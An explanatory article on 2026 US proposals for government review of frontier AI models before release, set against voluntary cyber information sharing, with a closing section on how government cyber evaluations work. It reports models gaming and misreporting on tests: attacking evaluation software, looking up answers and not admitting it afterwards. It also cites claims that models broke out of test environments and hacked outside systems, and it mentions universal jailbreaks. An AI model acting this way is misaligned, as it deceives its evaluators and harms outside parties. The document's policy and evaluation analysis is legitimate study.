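# Required government review of frontier AI models before release, compared with voluntary cybersecurity information sharing

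## How the two proposals arose

In 2026 the US government weighed two responses to artificial intelligence (AI) models that can find flaws in software and turn them into working attacks. The first would require the largest developers to give federal testers their most capable models before release. In the stronger versions, developers could not release them until the government consented. The second would bring AI companies into the programs through which businesses and federal agencies share information about cyberattacks, and would leave release decisions to the developers. Both proposals took shape in the weeks after April 7, when the AI developer Anthropic announced a model it would not offer to the general public because of its hacking ability.

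### Vulnerabilities, patches and exploits

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all build them, and people use the same model to draft letters, answer questions and write computer code. A model that writes code well can usually also find errors in code, which matters for security.

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one that existed for 16 years in FFmpeg, a free program that nearly every large video service relies on. FFmpeg splits each frame of video into slices and keeps a table of which slice owns each small block of the picture. Its programmers filled the empty entries with the number 65,535, meaning "no owner yet". This did no harm with real video, which has only a handful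 of slices per frame. But an attacker could build a frame with 65,536 slices, one of which would be numbered 65,535. FFmpeg would then treat an empty entry as a neighboring block in that slice, write data outside the memory set aside for the picture, and crash.

The software's maintainers fix a flaw by publishing a patch, a corrected piece of code that users then have to install. An attacker needs an exploit, an input or program that uses the flaw to do something the machine's owner never allowed. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* treats finding a vulnerability and developing an exploit as two separate skills, and an attack requires both. For example, Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to build a working exploit from the FFmpeg flaw.

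Attackers and defenders both look for flaws by reading code, guessing where it might fail and running it to check. Defenders report what they find to the maintainers, while attackers keep it secret and build an exploit. Defenders often build one too, because a working exploit is the best proof that a flaw is real. A patch does not end the danger immediately, because anyone can study it to identify the flaw and then attack unpatched machines. A tool that speeds up the search therefore helps whichever side uses it first, and it helps defenders only as fast as they can write and install patches.

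### What Anthropic announced

Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's researchers put a program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet and gave the model a short instruction to look for a security flaw. They ran many copies at once, each on a different file, starting with the files most likely to contain a flaw. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a machine remotely.

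The second skill worried Anthropic more. Its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the model produced 181 working exploits. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model in the evening for a way to take over a machine remotely and had a complete exploit the next morning. Anthropic had not trained the model to write exploits. According to Carlini and colleagues, the ability followed from general gains in coding, reasoning and working unaided, which also made the model better at patching flaws.

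These were a company's claims about its own product, and at first outsiders could check only a small part of them. Maintainers had patched fewer than 1% of the flaws, and describing the rest in public would have helped attackers. Anthropic published cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints of the unpublished reports, so that anyone could later confirm that it had held them in April. It also hired security professionals to review 198 of the model's reports, and they agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, also found a step up over earlier models.

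Anthropic held the model back to give defenders a head start before other models caught up. Carlini and colleagues compared language models with fuzzers, tools that feed a program millions of random inputs and watch for crashes. Fuzzers alarmed people when they first appeared, and they did help attackers, but today they are a standard means of defense. The researchers expected the same of language models in the long run, but thought attackers might gain the advantage in the short run if developers released such models carelessly. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, later named the model's ability to build complete attacks as a main motive for the restriction.

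Anthropic gave early access to eleven named partners: Microsoft, Apple, Google and Amazon Web Services; the hardware makers Nvidia, Cisco and Broadcom; the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also received access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use.

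The government soon became involved in the distribution as well. Officials pressed for federal agencies to get the model so that they could test their own networks. By May 21 the National Security Agency was using it, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Set to Sign AI Cybersecurity Directive as Soon as Thursday* (2026), and the White House had rejected Anthropic's plan to add several dozen more companies and organizations, citing security. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, described this as a kind of ad hoc licensing of a single model. He noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had performed close to Mythos Preview in tests, was spreading through OpenAI's own restricted program without the same scrutiny. Meanwhile, Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons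 or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk.

### The three agencies

Any federal response would have to run through existing agencies, and three recur in the debate. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the Commerce Department under voluntary agreements with developers. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that by November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but most of the debate uses theaforementioned name, Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's signals intelligence agency, intercepts foreign communications, protects the government's classified networks, and knows a great deal about breaking into computers. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure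 Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian federal networks and helps private operators of critical infrastructure, such as hospitals and utilities, defend theirs.

CAISI was the obvious candidate to review models, but it was small. Federal News Network's *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order* cites the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, as saying that the center had about 30 staff and had received $30 million in funding since 2024. On May 5 the center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it had with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that it had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with the safeguards reduced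 or removed so that testers could see what the model itself could do.

### May 2026

The idea of going further became public on May 4, when the *New York Times* reported that the White House was considering an executive order, and that one proposal included government review of new models. Two days later Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, confirmed on Fox Business that an order was under study. Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) quotes him as saying that future models that might create vulnerabilities should go through a process and be released to the public "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug". The comparison implied strict review, because a company may not sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it, and the company must supply the evidence.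 Insurance Journal (2026) reported that Hassett also thought it "really quite likely" that testing would extend to all AI companies, though he left it unclear whether the testing would be mandatory.

Hassett's colleagues quickly backed away from the comparison. That night Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, wrote on X that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers" and would rely on innovators rather than bureaucracy. On May 7 an unnamed senior official told Politico that Hassett's words had been "taken out of context a little bit" and that the White House wanted partnership with companies (*White House distances itself from tighter AI regulation*, 2026). The industry's worry was as much commercial as ideological. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank with funding from Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, pointed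 out that if one company got approval weeks or months before a competitor, the delay could seriously hurt the competitor's business.

More than one draft was in circulation. Mitchell (2026), in *Administration Mulls AI Regulation Executive Orders, but Substance in Flux*, reported that some officials wanted to make review before release a condition of government contracts. That would have put pressure on developers that sell to the government, but not on others.

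Then, on May 8, Bloomberg reported on a different draft, in a story that also ran in The Star as *US prepares AI security order that omits mandatory model tests* (2026). Under this draft, agencies would revamp their existing cybersecurity information-sharing programs to include AI companies, so that vulnerabilities in government networks and critical infrastructure would be easier to find and patch. The FBI and CISA already work with private firms to investigate hacks, limit the damage and share intelligence that helps victims recover. Firms cooperate because it makes them safer, and Bloomberg's sources expected AI companies to join for similar reasons. Developers would not have to let the government test a model before release or wait for its approval, and the sources said the earlier idea of mandatory approval was falling out of favor.

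The May 8 draft and Hassett's plan address partly different questions, though press coverage tended to treat the draft as the weaker substitute. Required approval determines whether a model may be released, while information sharing affects who learns of the security flaws it can find. An agency could block a model without fixing any of those flaws, and another model or a person could still discover them. A sharing program could get thousands of flaws patched but would have no means of stopping a developer from releasing a dangerous model. The proposals overlap because testers who get a model early can also use it to look for flaws, and a government could adopt both.

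Hassett qualified his remark on May 11, telling CNBC that "nobody has an idea" of creating "a giant new bureaucracy to approve AIs", according to The Star's *No new bureaucracy to police AI products in the US, Hassett says* (2026). Taken literally, this ruled out a large new agency but left open a required review by an existing one such as CAISI. Still, it read as a retreat because it followed Wiles's post and the Bloomberg report. David Sacks, who had stepped down in March as the White House's AI and crypto czar, gave a reason to drop approval altogether. He argued on Fox Business that Chinese models, among others, would have advanced hacking abilities within about six months whatever American developers did, so the urgent task was to harden the country's systems.

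Officials also disagreed about who should do the testing. The Commerce Department wanted CAISI to keep the lead, while the intelligence agencies wanted to do the work themselves. CAISI took down its web page about the new agreements within days of posting it. *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said the staff were told to remove the page but not why.

By May 20 a single draft order combined the two ideas. Axios' *Trump AI executive order seeks early government access to advanced models* (2026) described its two parts. The cybersecurity part encouraged AI companies and the government to share information on breaches. Under the other part, agencies would identify "covered frontier models" and assess them before release. Participation was voluntary, and developers could submit models up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated support.

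Trump was to sign the order on May 21. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some of the invited executives were already in the air. Trump said that he disliked parts of the text and did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Press accounts, which rest largely on unnamed officials, attribute the cancellation to a call from Sacks that morning and similar calls from Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies develop advanced models. Sacks reportedly feared that voluntary vetting would work as licensing in practice and that a later administration could easily make it mandatory. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, replied that the drafters had foreseen the objection and included a disclaimer against mandatory licensing. The disclaimer only partly answers the first fear, since a company may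 feel unable to refuse a formally voluntary request, and it hardly answers the second, since a later president can replace an executive order.

The president also faced pressure to require review. Earlier that week, the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and more than 60 other supporters of the president had signed a letter urging him to test and approve powerful models before release. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety rules, polled Republican voters and found that 87% favored giving the government power to block models that threaten national security.

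On June 2 Trump signed a narrowed order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. He told agencies to set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities and to design a voluntary review with up to 30 days of early access, and he said the review provisions should not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) noted that day that developers could still decline to show the government anything.

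## What a required review would demand

Hassett's comparison with the FDA suggested a single procedure, in which a company submits a product and waits for an answer. The proposals in Congress are more varied. Together they include four powers under the word "review", but most of the proposals would give the government only some of these powers.

The mildest requirement is notice, which means the developer has to tell the government that a model exists or is about to appear, usually with a description of what it can do. Access goes further and lets government testers use the model, or its files, before release. Testing means measuring what the model can do and how well its safeguards withstand attempts to bypass them. Approval means the developer may not release the model until the government consents.

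A law can provide for one part of a required review without the others. An agency may get access to a model but run out of time to test it. Congress could also require approval but leave the testing to private firms, as one bill now before the Senate would do.

A power to block a release is close to a power to approve it, but the two differ when officials do nothing. If the law requires approval, the model stays off the market until officials sign off, so an understaffed agency would hold up releases. The same agency would let models through if it could only block them, because developers could go ahead unless it acted in time. Since CAISI is so small, the choice between the two powers could matter more in practice than the legal definition of a dangerous model.

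### Bills that require access but not consent

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act is the oldest of the proposals. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced it in September 2025, six months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The bill would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing program. The department owns the national laboratories that design nuclear weapons, so it employs people used to running dangerous tests in secret. Any developer whose model took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train would have to take part and, on request, hand over the model's code, training data and weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it responds. A developer that released a model without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

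The bill requires developers only to take part in the testing program before release. A developer that gave the department everything it asked for could release its model even if the model did badly in the tests. The department would later use what it learned to draft a permanent system of oversight for Congress to consider. The bill has not passed, but the idea of using the laboratories still has support. In September 2026 Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wrote on X that meaningful legislation would have the laboratories' scientists test the most powerful models, as Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*.

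In July 2026, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (S.5061), which would have the NSA conduct the review instead. A developer would have to give the agency access to a frontier model at least 21 days before introducing it into commerce. That access would include the weights, configuration files and software the NSA would need to run the model itself.

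Handing over the weights would give the NSA much more control over a model than access through the developer's servers, where a tester can only send requests and the developer can watch, limit or cut off the work. With the weights, the NSA could run the model on its own classified machines, retrain it to remove its safeguards, and keep it. Spies would also have another place to steal the weights, which are the developer's most valuable asset. The clause that grants access does not limit what else the NSA may do with a model that writes exploits.

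After testing, the NSA's director would share guidance with the developer, which could ignore it. The law firm King & Spalding, in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), called the result a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime. Its lawyers found that the bill does not specify what happens if the NSA needs more than 21 days, how a company could dispute a test result, or how the company's staff could take part in a classified review. Release does not depend on finished tests, so a developer could presumably go ahead once the 21 days had passed.

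A developer that failed to give the NSA access would owe at least $100,000 for each day that the model was available without the agency's guidance. The fine would keep growing until the guidance arrived, and the bill sets no deadline for the NSA to send it. Before starting a case, the attorney general would have to give the developer seven days to comply by taking the model off the market and giving the NSA access. The minimum fine is small for a leading developer. A company with revenue of $5 billion over three years takes in about $4.6 million a day, and $100,000 is about 2% of that.

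It is unclear whether the bill would have covered Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected organizations. The relevant section's heading refers to testing before "public release", but the duty itself applies to any model a company introduces into commerce. Supplying a product to dozens of businesses is commerce in the ordinary sense, and on that reading the NSA would have had its 21 days. If a court relied on the heading, Anthropic would have had no duty to the agency. On either reading, a developer could probably use a model inside its own company without telling the NSA.

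S.5061 also includes a good deal of information sharing. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards body within the Commerce Department that houses CAISI, would work with CISA to collect voluntary reports of AI security and safety incidents. The NSA would run a secure test-bed where operators of critical infrastructure, and the companies that build their software, could try a model on their own systems before its release. A power company could see which flaws the model finds and start patching them. The waiting period would give defenders a head start like the one Anthropic gave its partners. Three weeks is a short time for patching, though, given how few of Mythos Preview's findings maintainers had patched when Anthropic announced the model.

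Warner proposed a longer wait in another bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. It would create an AI Safety Board and require access 45 days before release. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, blocked it on September 29.

Part of the industry accepts compulsory testing on similar terms. OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law would require CAISI to test models but would give it no power to block them, and a developer could release its model once the testing deadline had passed. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, objected in June that the blueprint's obligations have to be met in sequence, though it presents them as a list. Its severe-risk evaluations, outside audits and conditions on government purchases all depend on testing methods that nobody has yet developed. The same objection applies to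 most of the bills, which set dates for the duties but leave the methods to an agency.

### Proposals that would let the government stop a release

In September, Senate Majority Leader John Thune was negotiating an AI law with Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. According to Rozen, it would have given developers a "duty of care" to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The commerce secretary might have gained the power to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps, as Reuters reported in *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The negotiators wanted to let the government block certain models it judged unsafe and let companies challenge such a decision in federal court. States would have lost the right to enforce their own laws on some of the same risks.

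Much depends on whether the company or the government has to go to court. If an official can issue an order that the company must sue to lift, the model stays off the market during the lawsuit. If the government has to persuade a judge first, the model may be on sale, or its files online, before the judge rules. Rozen's sources described a right to challenge a decision, which suggests that the order would come first, but they also said that the negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have. The talks had stalled by September 29, and Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that it was unclear whether the senators could even introduce a bill before the November election.

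Anthropic showed members of Congress a confidential draft bill, which Politico obtained in October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes the terms. The government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Private evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine developers periodically. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.

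"Imminent" is a hard condition to meet for a model whose danger lies in hacking. Mythos Preview could write exploits for unpatched flaws, and a criminal group with the model might well have caused a billion dollars of damage. But the damage would have depended on who obtained the model and what they attacked, so a developer's lawyers could have argued in April that no particular attack was about to happen. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) wrote that the draft arguably made it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was. Anthropic's spokesperson called the draft's contents sensible policies that the company had been advocating since June.

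Cantwell went much further on October 7. Under her framework, published in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), NIST would write safety standards, and developers could not release a covered model until an independent audit confirmed that it met them. This is a form of approval in which an auditor gives the consent. Government and outside experts would share the testing. In *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), a committee aide told Roll Call that tests for help with nuclear or biological weapons might need national security expertise, whereas an outside firm might be able to test whether AI agents deceive their operators. The framework has no bill text, and its penalties are undecided. Earlier in the year, Cantwell co-sponsored a bill to have CAISI develop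 voluntary testing standards.

Two more proposals that included a power to stop releases appeared in the first days of December. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced one of them, the MONITOR Act, on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as a full licensing regime, in which no developer could release an advanced model without approval. The bill comes closer than any other to what Hassett seemed to have in mind in May, except that independent verification organizations would do the testing, under a new regulator in the Commerce Department.

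A day earlier, Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, had released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's models became more capable and require human oversight of the work, which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to ban fully automated AI research. The sponsors' earlier outline, announced in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), included civil penalties and emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

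Hashim and colleagues rank the SAFE AI Act above the MONITOR Act, even though the MONITOR Act is the one that requires approval for each model. There is a good case for that ranking, because an approval is only as good as the examination behind it, and an official who reads a private firm's report learns less than an evaluator who works in the developer's building. The SAFE AI Act also covers internal use. Jacobs gave a reason for this when she said that companies' models had broken out of test environments and hacked other companies' systems, which can happen before release. The draft's main weakness is delay. The emergency powers would apply almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months. An 18-month wait ending in December 2026 would have begun in June 2025, ten months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

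King & Spalding reports that leading AI companies have proposed a different kind of examiner, a self-regulatory body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organization that oversees American stockbrokers. The body's members would be the companies it supervised. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has discussed the idea with the AI companies, according to King & Spalding.

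Officials could also intervene only after something goes wrong. A bipartisan bill that Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, sponsored in July would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Such a law would not delay any launch. It would work for models that run on the developer's own servers, but not for open-weight models, because the developer cannot switch off copies that other people have downloaded.

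### Disclosure and audit

Other laws and bills would leave the release decision to the developer but require it to explain itself. House Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) on July 23 with five original cosponsors, including Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan. Its requirements increase with company size. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must provide transparency reports and report serious incidents, as the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* explains. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year. Above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, a licensed verification organization assesses whether the company has reduced catastrophic risk enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh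 it. None of these duties requires consent before release, although the July version included an emergency authority. That version would also have overridden some state laws. Trahan's later revision drops the override of stronger state laws and lets the government block dangerous models, but Obernolte has not formally joined it.

The states acted earlier. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model they release, and to tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours for such reports, and Illinois also has a frontier law. Under these laws, a developer can release a model that its own report describes as dangerous, so long as the report is honest and the company follows its published framework. The laws rely on publicity, fines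 and the fear of lawsuits. How they define an incident affects how much the public learns. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the California and New York laws with a House draft of June 2026. It finds that several kinds of incident count under the state laws only if they cause actual harm, such as a death or property loss, while the draft had no such requirement. A developer that caught a near miss might have had to report it under the draft but not under state law.

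### Which models a law would cover

Every proposal needs a test for which models it covers, and legislators have tried three: the computing power used to train the model, the size of the company developing it, and what the model can do.

Computing power is the simplest criterion to apply. Engineers estimate the number of operations needed to train a model as six times the number of weights in the model times the number of tokens, or word fragments, in its training data. A model with one trillion weights that learns from 17 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³, or roughly 10²⁶ operations, which is the threshold in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill and the FRONTIER Act. A developer can therefore work out whether the law will apply before training starts.

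Company size is nearly as easy to check, because revenue and spending appear in a firm's accounts. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation used revenue and spending thresholds in its May 2026 proposal for required review, and the FRONTIER Act adds them to its computing threshold. These thresholds exempt universities and start-ups from rules that only companies with large legal departments could follow. But size is only a rough guide to danger. It works as long as only rich companies can build the most capable models.

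Warner's S.5061 covers models based on their capability. It applies to a model, or a system combining several, that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy, or public health or safety. A new Artificial Intelligence Risk Board at NIST would decide how to measure this. Its members would come from NIST, the Commerce Department, CISA, the NSA and the Treasury, along with outside experts, who could include developers' employees. The board would have to meet within 120 days, but the bill sets no deadline for the measurements. Until the board produced them, developers would have to guess whether their models were covered. The voluntary review under the June order also covers models based on their capability, which is measured with a classified benchmark.

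Three difficult cases show where these tests fail. The first is distillation, in which a developer has a large model answer millions of questions and then trains a small one on the answers. The small model can pick up much of the large one's skill. If it has 8 billion weights and learns from 15 trillion tokens, its training takes about 7 × 10²³ operations, less than 1% of the threshold. The FRONTIER Act adds together a model's original training and any later changes to it, but a distilled model is a new model, so its count presumably starts from zero. A test based on company size would cover the small model if Google made it, but not if a start-up distilled it from a Google model. A capability test would cover it in both cases, provided that someone tested it.

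A model can be harmless when it can only write text but dangerous once it has tools, such as a program that lets it run code and connect to other machines. Adding tools involves no training, so it changes neither the computing total nor the size of the company. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by treating a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as a new feature, as a "substantial modification" that calls for a fresh look at catastrophic risk. This helps only if the model was already over the threshold. The words "could be modified to exhibit" in S.5061 seem broad enough to cover such a model from the start. But testers would still have to think of the right tools during the 21 days, and the bill doesn't expressly require the developer to return to the NSA when it adds new ones.

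In the third case, a stranger downloads an open-weight model and retrains it to remove its safeguards, which may cost a few hundred dollars. If the original took more than 10²⁶ operations, the FRONTIER Act's method of counting could make the altered version a frontier model too, and the stranger would arguably owe the government transparency reports. A hobbyist is unlikely to file them. A size threshold would exempt him. A capability test would nominally cover the altered model, but S.5061 puts its duties on the "provider" without defining the word, and its remedy of withdrawing the model from commerce cannot work once thousands of people have copies. It would be better to act before the original developer publishes the files. S.5061 could apply then, because the original is a model that someone "could" modify, but on that reading almost any capable open-weight model would qualify.

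Capability is the only one of the three tests that tracks the danger in all these cases, but it needs measurements that work, and a developer has to examine a model before it can know whether the law requires an examination. A law could use computing power or company size to decide which developers must test their models, and use the results to decide which models go to the government. This would still exempt small developers. Under the FRONTIER Act, the gap would widen over time, because the regulator may raise the computing threshold but not lower it. Better training methods keep reducing the computing power a given skill requires, so a fixed threshold covers fewer of the dangerous models each year.

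### Where the proposals stood in December 2026

None of the federal proposals had become law by early December. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse. King & Spalding thought in July that Warner's bill was unlikely to pass in time. Sponsors can reintroduce their bills in the new Congress, which the Democrats will control, and Cantwell may chair the Commerce Committee again. The three bills that Hashim and colleagues take most seriously, the MONITOR, SAFE AI and FRONTIER Acts, all give the government some power to block a model, and none overrides stronger state laws. Only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor. Any of them would normally need the signature of the president, who chose a voluntary review in June.

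| Proposal | Agency | Coverage | Waiting period | Power to block | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill (2025) | Energy Department | More than 10²⁶ operations | No fixed period; developer must take part in testing | Only if the developer does not take part | At least $1 million a day |
| Warner's S.5061 | NSA; board at NIST | Capability | 21 days | No | At least $100,000 a day |
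| Thune-Cruz-Klobuchar talks | Commerce Department | Most advanced capabilities | Not settled | Yes, subject to challenge in court | Not settled |
| Anthropic's draft | Commerce Department; private evaluators | Frontier models | None | Only for an imminent risk above 50 casualties or $1 billion | — |
| Cantwell's framework | NIST; independent auditors | Models that could cause catastrophic harm | Until an audit confirms the standards | Yes, if the audit does not confirm them | Undecided; civil or criminal |
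| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Commerce Department; verification organizations | More than 10²⁶ operations, with tiers by company size (July text) | None | Yes, for dangerous models | — |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Commerce Department, including CAISI | Frontier models, including internal use | Until government testing | Yes | Civil penalties |
| MONITOR Act | Commerce Department; verification organizations | Advanced models | Until approval | Yes, by withholding approval | — |

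## Whether government tests can tell a dangerous model from a safe one

If the law required approval, officials would use test results to decide whether a company could release its model. Under a voluntary review, they would share the results and the company would decide. Both need the same tests, and neither works if a dangerous model looks harmless in them. Much of the public evidence on these tests comes from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has measured models' hacking skills since 2023.

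### How testers run a cyber evaluation

Testers first need access to the model, preferably without the filters that ordinary users encounter. AISI switches off the developers' filters for its tests, and CAISI's agreements with companies often allow it to do the same. The form of access can also limit which tests they can run. In July 2026 the two institutes tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, days before the company was due to publish the weights. CAISI (2026) reported that they could run only some of their usual tests because of how the model was hosted.

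A language model only produces text, so testers connect it to a scaffold, a program that carries out the commands the model writes and returns the output. The model can then scan a network, run code and read the error messages. Testers also limit how many tokens the model can use, which affects the results because a model usually gets further if it can work longer. AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per task in its older tests and up to 100 million in its simulated attacks.

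The simplest tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model breaks into a small system to find a hidden string of characters. Each one tests a single skill. ExploitBench, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, tests a model's ability to turn a known flaw into a working exploit. It uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and records how far the model gets with each, from crashing the program to running code of the attacker's choice. A cyber range is a simulated network in which the model has to carry out a whole attack. AISI's range "The Last Ones" has about 20 machines, and the attack takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to controlling it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it.

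Testers repeat each task, since a model may succeed once and fail the next time. They also have to check how the model succeeded. CAISI found three instances in which OpenAI's GPT-5 solved a public hacking challenge by finding the answer online. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it examined sometimes tried to break the rules, for example by attacking the evaluation software. The models did not reliably report this when AISI asked them afterwards. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes a result, which takes time.

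The next step is to compare the score with a threshold, but there is little public information about this step. The institutes' reports mostly compare models with one another. For example, CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, "probably" had the strongest hacking ability of any open-weight model when it came out. That ranking doesn't settle whether anyone should have stopped the release. Trump's June order has the NSA set a threshold with a classified benchmark. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both writes the standard and decides which models meet it, so no qualified outsider could catch a mistake.

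Finally, testers turn the safeguards on and try to get past them. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks during the joint test. In February AISI described an automated method that worked even against the best-defended systems. It produces universal jailbreaks, which are inputs that get around a model's safeguards across many requests. Safeguards may matter as much as underlying ability if a model runs only on its developer's servers, but they matter much less for an open-weight model, because users can remove them.

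### Test results in 2026

The AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos Preview ten attempts at The Last Ones, a simulated attack with 32 steps. The model completed it three times, and was the first to complete it at all. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. It also solved 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. But it got stuck in the ordinary office computers before reaching the equipment, so the failure doesn't show that it was bad at attacking the equipment.

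AISI then received a newer version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts.

Kimi K3 managed it once in ten attempts. It reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. The difference was clearer on ExploitBench, where the strongest models gained the ability to run any code they chose in about 20 of the 41 tasks and Kimi K3 did so in none.

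By then The Last Ones was becoming too easy for the best models, and AISI built harder ranges. Its hardest, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a network with separate corporate, management and research sections, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and automated protection on its machines. The model starts from a computer with hacking tools but no password for the network. It has to obtain the hash, or scrambled form, of the password for the main administrator account in the research section. The designers planted a route for the attacker in The Last Ones but not in Zero Energy.

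On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that these two OpenAI models had succeeded in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). A typical run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

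### Ten runs and a yes-or-no decision

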